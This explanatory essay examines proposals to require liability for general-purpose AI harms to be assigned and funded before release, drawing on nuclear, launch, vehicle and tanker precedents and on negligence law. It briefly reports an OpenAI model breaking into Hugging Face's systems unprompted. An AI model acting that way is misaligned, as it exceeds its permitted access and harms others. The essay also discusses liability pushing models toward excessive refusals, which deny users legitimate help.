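# Requiring liability to be assigned before a general-purpose AI model is released

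## What the rule requires and the legal terms it uses

The rule would bar a developer from releasing a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind Claude, GPT and Gemini, until the law or a binding contract names who must pay for the harm the model causes, and that party has shown that it can pay. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Courts usually decide who is liable, and for how much, after someone gets hurt and sues. Lawmakers have reversed that order for a few dangerous activities. For instance, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must show where compensation would come from before it gets a licence.

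This rule is a family of proposals and precedents, some from AI policy and many from older industries, that differ over who should pay, how much and for what. A close match in AI policy is the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for a new regulation. The regulation would have required operators of listed high-risk AI systems to pay for harm without any proof of fault, and to carry insurance for it. The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it was not legally binding.

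The rule contains three separate requirements. Liability must be *assigned*, meaning that the law or a contract already specifies who must pay for a given harm. It must be *funded*, meaning that this party has shown it can pay through insurance, its own assets or a shared pool. There must also be a *release gate*, meaning that the developer cannot release the model until it has proved assignment, funding or both.

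Rules for cars show how these differ. A country can hold careless drivers liable for the injuries they cause without checking whether they could pay compensation. It can also require every driver to buy insurance, and it can refuse to register a car until the owner shows proof of insurance. For most activities, such as cycling, legal systems assign liability but don't check whether people could pay.

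### Who can be liable, and for what

A *tort* is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the victim can sue for money. Most accident cases involve *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but one who does so during an unforeseeable heart attack is not. Under *strict liability*, a person is liable no matter how much care they took. For example, someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if they built a high fence. *Product liability* is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. If a kettle's defective handle snaps and the cook is scalded, the cook can claim against the manufacturer and often the shop.

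The law is partly unsettled on which of these covers the companies that train AI models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them in the United States today. Product liability may apply too, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

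Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay the full damages a court could award and so are not fully deterred by them. For example, if a tenant with $800 in the bank leaves a pan on the stove and burns down a block of flats, a court can award the owners millions, but they will collect only $800.

The two kinds of company that matter most for AI are the *developer*, which trains a model and decides to release it, and the *deployer*, which uses the model or builds it into its own product or service. A dental practice that uses a model to answer its appointment line is a deployer. Statutes define these roles differently. According to the government news site Báo Chính phủ, Vietnam's AI law adds a "provider", which puts a system on the market or into use under its own name. The law's definition of a developer also includes anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for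 a particular purpose) while directly controlling the method, the data or the model's parameters. One small firm could be a developer, provider and deployer at once. A rule that makes "the developer" pay therefore has to specify which developer.

A *general-purpose model* is one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The same model can draft a complaint to a landlord, fix a payroll program and translate a museum leaflet. A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly defined the term similarly, as a model that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and is suited to many downstream applications. The bill excluded models used for development, prototyping or research before their release on the market. That exclusion makes sense if the aim is to reduce paperwork for laboratories, but it would be awkward in a rule that requires liability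 to be assigned before release, because such a rule has to apply to models that are not yet on the market.

### An attack on a hospital network

In a hypothetical case, a small software company (the deployer) builds an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, on a developer's model. A stranger misuses the agent to shut down a hospital network. Losses come to $400 million, and eight patients suffer injuries. The deployer has $5 million in assets and pays the developer $200,000 a year for the model. The developer has $300 million of liability insurance.

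The attack is plausible. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that one of its models had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The stranger is liable under any sensible law but almost certainly can't pay for the $400 million loss. If the deployer is the only other party liable, the victims can collect about $5 million. If the developer is liable, they can reach the insurance policy, which would cover three-quarters of the loss. If they can sue neither company, the hospital network and the patients, or their insurers, bear the loss.

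The law always leaves a loss with someone, so in a weak sense every loss is already assigned before a model is released. A statute that made people harmed by AI misuse bear their own losses would be clear about who pays, and a developer could cite it and release a model the next day. Presumably nobody who favours the rule wants that, so the rule has to limit who may be assigned liability. The European Parliament's position was that whoever creates, maintains, controls or interferes with an AI system should be accountable for the harm it does. Its draft also voided any agreement by which an operator limited the rights of the people its system harmed.

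The rule needs a separate provision for harm caused by outsiders who interfere with an AI system. Under the European Parliament's draft, the operator of a system not on the high-risk list would have had to pay if the third party who interfered with it was "untraceable or impecunious". Article 29 of Vietnam's AI law, in the translation from LuatVietnam (2025), makes the hijacker liable for the loss, and the deployer or provider shares it only if their own fault let the hijacker in. If the hijacker disappeared and both companies had been careful, the hospital network could claim against the operator under the European draft, but under Vietnam's law it could claim only against the missing hijacker.

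But both texts describe tampering, and a stranger who only opens an account and types instructions may not have tampered with anything. That could help the hospital network in Vietnam. If the agent counted as high-risk, another part of Article 29 would require the deployer to compensate victims even if everyone had run the system according to the regulations. The deployer would then owe $400 million but could pay only $5 million.

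### What AI laws already demand

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, is an example of assigning liability without funding it. Article 29 makes the deployer pay but doesn't require it to have the money to do so. The deployer may recover what it paid from the provider or developer if they have agreed to that. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that developers are not automatically liable without fault, a contract or some other legal basis. A deployer that wants the developer to reimburse it therefore has to negotiate for that in advance, and a customer that pays the developer $200,000 a year may not have much leverage.

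At least one AI law already requires insurance. Since 5 January 2025, Russia has required insurance for harm to other people's life, health or property inside its "experimental legal regimes", according to Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025). These regimes are regulatory sandboxes, in which named participants may test digital technology under special rules for a limited time and in a limited area. If an AI system causes harm, the regulator must set up a commission to establish what happened, and the commission's findings can lead to a participant's suspension.

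The Russian law is much less clear about whose liability the insurance covers. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence*, object that it does not define precisely enough who is liable, given how many specialists help build an AI system. A Russian liability policy can cover only the party who bears the liability, so a participant who buys cover for the developer may later learn in court that it needed the cover itself. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also object that each sandbox's own programme sets the insured events and sums, which they say should be fixed by statute in a compulsory scheme.

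Kazakhstan's position is less clear. Kupbayeva, in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*, reported that legislators had accepted a Senate amendment making liability insurance for harm from AI systems mandatory, where an earlier version had made it voluntary. Yet Article 24 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* only refers compensation to the Civil Code and insurance to "the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan", so any duty to insure would have to come from another statute. It is also unclear who would pay. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, point out that the law never defines a developer, which makes it hard to divide responsibility between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI and the local firm that builds on its model.

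California's SB 53 covers the most capable models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, and it also requires incident reporting (McGuireWoods, 2025). A developer can meet these requirements without setting aside money to compensate victims.

None of these four laws requires someone to both accept liability for a general-purpose model and show that they can pay before the model is released. Russia's comes closest because it requires every sandbox programme to include insurance terms, but it governs entry to a sandbox, not the public release of a model.

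### Naming a payer and setting a sum

One explanation for the gap is that general-purpose models fit badly with normal licensing. Before a reactor opens, engineers can list the main ways it might fail, and they know how many people live nearby. But users discover most of a general-purpose model's uses after its release. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia* summarises an Australian policy paper that separates AI systems with known or foreseeable high-risk uses from general-purpose models "where all possible applications and risks cannot be foreseen". Ramakrishnan calls such models "polymathic" because they work across many fields, and "protean" because they can act as a chatbot, a tool or an agent.

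The European Parliament's draft would have listed every high-risk type of system and every critical sector in an annex. The Commission would have reviewed the annex at least every six months, and each change would have taken effect six months after its adoption, so a new danger could have gone unlisted for about a year. To address this delay, the resolution would have applied strict liability to an unlisted system that had caused repeated serious incidents, and backdated any later listing to the first of them. Backdating works well enough to assign liability, but it does not fund compensation, because nobody can buy insurance retroactively. The draft therefore suggested special compensation funds for harm from systems that were not yet on the list.

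A rule can name who pays without listing the possible harms. "The developer pays for any injury or property damage its model causes" is complete on the day of release and covers harms that nobody has thought of yet, just as the rule for tiger-keepers works without a list of the ways a tiger can hurt someone. A legislature can write such a rule without knowing how the model will be used, though whether the rule would be wise or fair is a separate question.

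A regulator that requires proof that whoever must pay for harm can do so has to decide how much money they need to have available, which takes some estimate of the harm the model might cause.

A legislature can simply set a figure, as the European Parliament did. Its draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses, with all the victims of a single operation of the system sharing those amounts. If the hospital agent had been on the list, the eight patients would have shared at most €2 million, or €250,000 each if their injuries were equal, and the hospital network would have received at most €1 million. Someone would have been liable and insured for those amounts, but the victims would have borne roughly 99% of the $400 million loss unless they had a claim under some other law.

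Even these caps depended on an assumption about the likely harm. The draft justified its low ceiling on the ground that it concerned damage to a single person from a single operation of an AI system. That assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian but poor for an agent that can shut down several hospitals at once. To set a cap that fits losses of the latter kind, a regulator has to estimate how large they get and how often they happen, and there may be very little to base the estimate on when the model is released.

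## How existing licences settle liability first

Regulators of nuclear reactors and rockets have had just as little evidence to work with. Congress wrote the US rules on nuclear liability in 1957, when the industry was only beginning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets an insurance amount for each commercial space launch it licenses, although decades after its first licence no launch had killed or seriously injured a bystander. Both regimes still set a sum, but by quite different methods.

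### Nuclear reactors

The Price-Anderson Act, in the U.S. Code section *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, makes it a condition of every power reactor's licence that the operator maintain "financial protection" against claims from the public. For reactors of at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States, the operator must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. That amount is $500 million per site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

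Congress tied the required sum to the insurance market, so it didn't need to know how bad an accident could be. The sum has grown with the market. Private insurers offered $140 million of cover in 1979, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The sum is now $500 million, and that cover costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year.

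Operators pay nothing towards the second layer of cover until claims from an accident exceed $500 million. The operators of all 95 covered reactors then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, so an operator in Arizona would help pay for a meltdown in Georgia. This layer comes to about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge brings the total cover for one accident to roughly $16.3 billion. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. In the meantime, the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which the operators would repay with interest.

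Liability stops at the total of the two layers. If an accident costs more, Congress has committed itself to review what happened and do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators never pay for cover against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster lends this criticism some support. Media reports put the damage to the public there at more than $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three reactors on one US site would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay them more slowly or not at all. No US accident has tested either claim. The largest payout, about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island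 in 1979, was well within the first layer.

Operators also give up most of their defences. They must assume liability for all damages that courts award to the public for nuclear harm. After a severe release of radiation, they cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. The cover extends to incidents that thieves or saboteurs cause.

An operator proves its cover with fairly ordinary paperwork. The NRC's current rules, published in the eCFR as *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, require it to file a copy of its insurance policy and a certificate from the insurer, or three years of audited accounts if it plans to pay from its own resources. Every year it must also guarantee its share of the second layer, for example with a letter of credit or evidence that it could raise the cash within three months. The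 NRC writes its approval into the licence, which it can suspend or revoke if the cover later falls short.

For smaller reactors, whose operators need between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover, the NRC uses a formula. It multiplies $185 by the reactor's maximum heat output in kilowatts, and then by a population factor between 1 and 2. To find the factor, the NRC divides the population of each nearby district by the square of its distance in miles and adds the results. A total of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1, and a total above 9,000 gives a factor of 2. For example, if a reactor has a heat output of 250 megawatts and the only nearby district is a town of 50,000 people five miles away, the total is 50,000 ÷ 25 = 2,000. That gives a factor of 1.2, so the operator needs 250,000 × $185 × 1.2 = $55.5 million of cover. The formula doesn't account for the reactor's design, but anyone can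 apply it with a map and census data.

If a law like Price-Anderson covered AI developers, the victims of the hospital attack would be compensated in full. The developer could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful, and sabotage by a stranger would not cancel the cover. The first $300 million would come from the developer's insurance. If the country had five licensed developers, each would then contribute $20 million towards the remaining $100 million.

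### Space launches

The FAA tries to estimate the loss a launch could cause. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* bars anyone from beginning a licensed launch until they show that they meet the insurance rules. A launch company must normally submit evidence of insurance at least 30 days before the launch, or 60 days if it plans to cover claims in some other way.

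The amount depends on the *maximum probable loss*, the greatest loss from injury or property damage that the FAA can reasonably expect the launch to cause. The FAA counts a loss as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million for harm to the public, or at least one in a hundred thousand for damage to government property.

In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) explained how it gets from a rocket to a dollar figure. It simulates thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable way the rocket could fail at each moment of the flight, and gives each accident a probability. For each one, a computer model predicts where every fragment would land and how many people it would kill or seriously injure. The FAA then adds up the results to get a curve that shows the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. If N is the number of casualties, the figure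 that matters is the largest n for which

P(N ≥ n) ≥ 1/10,000,000.

Suppose the simulations give a one in eight million chance of at least 20 casualties, and a one in twelve million chance of at least 21. The FAA would plan for 20. It had valued each casualty at $3 million since its first licence in 1988, so casualty losses would come to $60 million, and it would use a similar curve for buildings to estimate property damage. An FAA-commissioned study recommended roughly doubling the $3 million figure.

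Until 2015 the FAA used a much cruder method. It estimated the area that debris would cover and the number of people likely to be there, increased that number to account for fires and collapsing buildings, and added 50 percent for property damage. The results did not necessarily match the actual risks of a launch, but they tended to be too high, which limited what the government might have to pay. Launch companies bought insurance on that basis for more than twenty years. A regulator can evidently start with a rough method and improve it later, provided that the rough method overestimates the risk.

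The required insurance never exceeds $500 million for harm to the public and $100 million for government property, and it can be lower if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. Above the insured amount, the government covers claims up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $3 billion by 2016. SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill extended this arrangement through September 2028. But the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §50915*, lets the government pay only if Congress provides the money. The launch company, or whoever else is legally liable, bears any loss beyond the government's coverage. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page states that the maximum probable loss "is NOT the maximum possible loss".

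The rules also require the policy to stay valid if the launch company goes bankrupt, stops paying the premium or breaks the policy's conditions, which protects victims from disputes between the company and its insurer. The policy must also cover the company's customers, contractors and subcontractors, so a victim doesn't have to work out which of them made the faulty valve. The participants sign waivers of claims against one another. An AI law could copy the first requirement almost word for word. Without it, the hospital network might get nothing if a deployer had misdescribed its safeguards to its insurer.

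### Self-driving cars

Under section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, "the insurer is liable for that damage". Summaries of British law often describe the manufacturer as strictly liable, which is not what the section provides. The victim doesn't have to show that the driver was careless or that the software was defective. If nobody has insured the car, the owner can be liable instead.

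After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable under existing negligence and product law, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). The manufacturer may therefore bear the loss in the end, but only if the insurer can make a case against it. Parliament decided who pays the pedestrian, but left the harder question of who was responsible to be settled between the insurer and those it claims against.

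Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* also stops the insurer from using policy terms to escape this liability except, under section 4, when the owner has altered the car's software or hasn't installed critical updates. Even then, the insurer has to pay an injured stranger and can only try to recover the money from the owner afterwards. A similar rule would suit a model that a customer has fine-tuned against the developer's terms.

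A second statute, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, governs permission to put the cars on the road. It requires every authorised vehicle to have a designated "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. Section 6, *Authorised self-driving entities*, requires the entity to ensure that the car continues to pass the legal test for driving itself. The entity owes this duty to the regulator, and the duty doesn't make it liable to everyone the car injures, a point the summaries may get wrong. Ministers can set conditions for becoming such an entity, and could presumably ask for proof of funds. Schedule 1 of the Act includes a fallback procedure for withdrawing authorisation when the entity is defunct. Any law on AI developers would also have to deal with defunct entities.

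Only the insurance half of this system is in operation. Goudkamp, a legal scholar, notes that the liability rules took effect on 21 April 2021 everywhere in the United Kingdom except Northern Ireland. Wright, Argo and Machin found in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025) that almost all of the later Act still needed secondary legislation. Carrilho (2026) gives 2027 as the government's target for completing that legislation.

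Under a British-style rule, the victims of the hospital attack would claim from the deployer's insurer, which would then decide whether to sue the developer. The victims would benefit only if the deployer had enough cover, and a software company with $5 million in assets probably couldn't buy $400 million of it.

### Oil tankers

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which most shipping nations have joined, makes a tanker's owner liable for oil pollution without proof of fault, up to a limit that rises with the ship's tonnage. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have a certificate of insurance. Member states must enforce this requirement on any such ship that enters or leaves their ports, whatever flag it flies. Victims can sue the insurer directly. The United States has not joined but runs a similar scheme.

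The insurance requirement can stop trade altogether. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals were then closed to those ships, so they stopped taking Iranian cargoes and Iran's exports plummeted. The cutoff was unrelated to oil spills. A legislature that makes insurance a condition of releasing AI models would probably give insurers, and governments with power over insurers, some control over which models are released.

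The treaty also differs from Price-Anderson in that a shipowner owes nothing if someone else caused the spill entirely and on purpose. If an AI law copied this exception, the developer in the hospital case would argue that the stranger caused all the harm. The hospital network would then have to argue that the model or the agent was partly to blame, which is the sort of dispute strict liability is supposed to avoid.

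### Makers who refused to start

In the next two cases, the makers or their insurers would not go ahead until the law had moved liability elsewhere, although no regulator was holding the activity back.

In early 1976 a swine flu virus killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the vaccine, and the manufacturers would not supply it without cover. By most accounts the insurers worried less about known side effects than about the number of lawsuits that could follow when an entire country takes the same product. That summer an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in Philadelphia, which turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, alarmed Congress, and in August it passed the National Swine Flu Immunization Program Act. Under the Act, anyone injured by the vaccine had to claim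 against the federal government, which could recover the money from a negligent manufacturer.

Vaccinations began in October and stopped in December, after doctors had noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among the more than 40 million people who had received the shot. The expected pandemic never came. The insurers' fears were reasonable, since roughly 4,000 people filed claims and the government eventually paid out about $100 million of taxpayers' money. In 1978 it agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not have to prove negligence.

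The SAFETY Act of 2002 dealt with a similar reluctance after the September 11 attacks. Makers of products such as bomb detectors feared ruinous lawsuits if an attack succeeded despite their product. Under the Act, a seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The Department cannot demand more than the market reasonably offers, or so much that the premium would distort the product's price. If terrorists then strike, the seller's liability cannot exceed the amount of insurance it was required to carry.

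Congress assigned and funded liability in both cases, but did not protect victims equally. A person with Guillain-Barré syndrome could claim from the US Treasury. The SAFETY Act caps a seller's liability at its insurance, and victims of a terrorist attack whose losses exceed that cap have no comparable fund to claim from. CSIS suggests a federal framework for AI similar to the SAFETY Act, so this difference could matter to the hospital network.

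### The common procedure

| Activity | Who defines the hazard | Who pays first | Basis for the sum | Who checks | What stops the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Congress: nuclear harm to the public | The operator's insurer, then all operators | The most that insurers will sell, plus a fixed maximum per reactor | NRC | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| Space launch | FAA, by simulating accidents | The launch company's insurer, then the government | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million for the public | FAA | No launch without proof of cover |
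| Self-driving cars (UK) | Parliament: accidents while the car drives itself | The car's insurer | Motor insurance law | Transport ministers, for the authorisation | Loss of authorisation, once the 2024 Act is in force |
| Oil tankers | Treaty: oil pollution damage | The shipowner's insurer | The ship's tonnage | The state that issues the certificate, and the port | Refusal of entry to port |
| 1976 swine flu vaccine | Congress: injury from the vaccine | The federal government | No fixed limit | Nobody, since the government pays | Manufacturers' refusal to supply |
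| Anti-terrorism products | Department of Homeland Security, product by product | The seller's insurer | Cover that the Department requires, within what the market offers | Department of Homeland Security | Sellers' reluctance to sell |

An insurer usually pays first, except in the case of the vaccine. Most of these laws limit how much insurance anyone must buy, but Britain's compulsory motor insurance has a limit only for property damage, not for death or injury.

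### Which parts fit a general-purpose model

Naming who pays is the part of existing licences that transfers best to AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so a statute could single them out as Price-Anderson singles out reactor operators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds on this by proposing a specialised insurer for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. However, with so few developers, each would owe more. Price-Anderson raises $15 billion from 95 reactors, while five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise the same amount.

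Regulators could also use these checks for AI models, because they can read an insurance certificate or audited accounts without understanding how a model works. They could require, as the FAA does, that the insurance policy remain valid even when the policyholder misbehaves.

Defining the hazard is harder. An AI statute could copy the launch rules, which cover any bodily injury or property damage that results from the launch. But launch insurance limits apply separately to each occurrence, which works because a launch failure is a single event in a known place. Suppose the stranger in the hospital case posts the method online, and within a month other people use it to shut down 40 hospital networks, causing $400 million in losses at each. If the shutdowns count as one occurrence under the developer's $300 million policy, each network gets an average of $7.5 million. If they count as 40,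 each could get $300 million, and the insurer would owe $12 billion. CSIS warns that one model's failure could cause thousands of losses at once among unrelated policyholders. A statute would therefore have to specify what counts as one occurrence.

Regulators can't yet set the sum for AI models the way the FAA does. The FAA doesn't need a history of injuries because it knows how debris falls and where people live. There is no comparable theory for predicting what millions of users will try to do with a new model, or how many of the malicious ones will succeed. A regulator could still simulate particular attacks, and the results might be useful, but it couldn't justify assigning a probability of one in ten million to any of them.

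A legislature could avoid the estimate by requiring as much cover as insurers will sell, as Congress did for reactors. For AI that may not be much. CSIS puts the top limits of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million, and reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of cover in total. The required sum would at least be easy to determine, and it could rise as the insurance market grew.

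It could also use a rough measure of size, like a tanker's tonnage or a reactor's heat output. For AI, the obvious candidates are the number of users and the computing power used in training, which California's SB 53 already uses to decide which models it covers. Tonnage works because a bigger tanker can spill more oil, but no one knows whether a model trained with twice the computing power can do twice the damage. A small model with poor safeguards might be worse than a large one with good ones. The population factor has no equivalent for AI, since a model has no fixed site and its users may live anywhere.

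Whether a regulator can stop a model from being used depends on how the developer releases it. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, a regulator can order the developer to switch it off when its insurance lapses, much as the NRC can suspend a reactor's licence. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, a regulator could demand proof of funds before publication but could not recall the model afterwards. Regulators would also need to rethink how long cover must last. Insurance for an orbital launch can end 30 days after the payload separates from the rocket, but people may still be running a downloaded model years after its developer has gone out of business.

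## Finding who pays today under negligence law and contracts

In a country with no special law on AI harm, contracts and negligence law would mostly determine who pays if a general-purpose model released today caused harm. Contracts divide losses among the companies that signed them. Negligence law determines what those companies owe to everyone else, including the hospital network, which has no contract with either company.

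### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a roofer leaves a ladder untied overnight and it falls onto a parked car. To win a negligence claim, the car's owner must prove that the roofer had a *duty* to take reasonable care, that he *breached* it, that the breach *caused* the harm, and that the harm is a kind of *damage* the law compensates. The car's owner can prove all four without difficulty, but a person harmed by a stranger's misuse of an AI model would find it much harder.

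In the United States, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care to the people it endangers. Ramakrishnan argues that this covers a developer who enables a criminal to hurt someone. But judges can rule, on policy grounds, that no duty exists in a whole class of cases. American courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have a driving licence, though some customers will predictably cause accidents. By contrast, the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. In the hospital case, the developer would argue that it owed no duty because its model is like a car, while the hospital network would argue that the developer did owe one because the model is more like anthrax.

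English courts have decided few cases about AI. Their main guide is a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge. One of its examples is software that misreads hospital scans. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the company that built the software may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to notice. The developer of the underlying model may owe one too. One of the statement's more surprising findings, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, is that developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger".

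To prove breach, the hospital network must show that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently. It might find that the developer never tested how well the model could attack computer networks, or ignored warnings from its own monitoring. Other companies' precautions would also help its case, because a developer without similar precautions would have to explain why. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic released one powerful model first to selected parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, and how OpenAI lets users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work.

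To prove causation, the hospital network must show that the harm would not have happened without the model, which is difficult if the stranger could have used a rival's model or one downloaded for free. It must also show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. If it complains that the developer skipped a week of testing, it must show that the tests would have revealed the danger and led the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard. Ramakrishnan expects American courts to be fairly lenient about this. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. One federal appeals court has held that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

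The hospital network could lose most of its claim on the last element, damage. Negligence law readily compensates people for injury and property damage, but it compensates purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The eight patients clearly qualify for compensation. If most of the $400 million is income lost from cancelled operations, a court might refuse to compensate the network for that income, however careless the developer was.

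### Foreseeability and the stranger's crime

A careless defendant is liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, so the outcome can depend on how precisely a court describes the harm. Courts generally ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child.

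This approach favours the hospital network, because developers foresee cyberattacks in general, even though none could foresee that this stranger would turn this agent on this network. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose their precautions against serious cyberattacks, and a company that has published its precautions can hardly argue that it never expected an attack.

The UK statement is more favourable to developers. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) are usually less likely to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". A&O Shearman also discusses why any particular use of such a model is hard to call foreseeable. This reasoning is reasonable for a use nobody had thought of, but less convincing for hacking, which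 developers test for.

Even a foreseeable crime can break the *chain of causation*, meaning the law no longer treats the earlier carelessness as a cause of the harm. If a burglar climbs the roofer's ladder into a neighbour's bedroom, the roofer will say that the burglar made a free choice. The UK statement gives the example of a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives but is not generally liable when they do. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce would make an exception if the AI was "obviously dangerous", or if the company had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. It adds that the more general-purpose the AI is, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the exception to apply.

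American law probably gives the hospital network a better chance. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a crime does not shield a careless defendant from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A locksmith who leaves a jeweller's door open overnight cannot escape liability by blaming the thief. But courts do not always rule this way. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court dismissed victims' claims against the companies that they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb, because it held that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the injuries.

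How the developer released the model could decide this point in either country. If the stranger used the developer's own servers, and monitoring software had flagged the account a week earlier, the developer could have stopped the attack. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done so after release, so the hospital network would have to argue that publishing the model was itself careless.

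The taskforce considers liability more likely when nobody asked for the attack, as when an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In England, then, the hospital network would have a stronger claim for the same damage if the agent had attacked it unprompted than if a criminal had ordered the attack.

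### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most scholars who write about AI liability want to replace negligence with something stricter, or at least add to it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main basis for suing the developers of foundation models.

One of his reasons is the breadth of negligence law. A model can do harm after a thief steals it from the developer's servers, while the developer is using it internally, or after the developer gives a copy to an untrustworthy partner. Product liability, even if it applies to models, covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Some scholars would instead hold developers liable for their models as employers are liable for employees, but a model that a user has downloaded no longer acts on the developer's behalf. Under negligence law, a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable care in all these cases.

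He also argues that strict liability would make models less useful. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine, and a few of them use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it would train the model to refuse these questions far too often, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

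Supporters of strict liability, such as the legal scholars Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, reply that the government could subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that even a generously subsidised developer would want its model to refuse the risky question. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and no legislature is likely to design one. This argument is convincing for medical information but weaker for a model that can attack a network by itself, since we may want developers to be very reluctant to offer that capability. Ramakrishnan responds that network defenders need strong hacking tools too, and may need them more as such models spread.

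Another argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes. Under strict liability it would lose everything in a disaster, whichever one it chose, so its expected loss is the chance of disaster multiplied by $5 billion:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Total cost to developer |
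|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, even though moving to the advanced one would cost just $40 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Negligence law can change that choice if courts would treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, whereas the basic programme would cost it $60 million in total.

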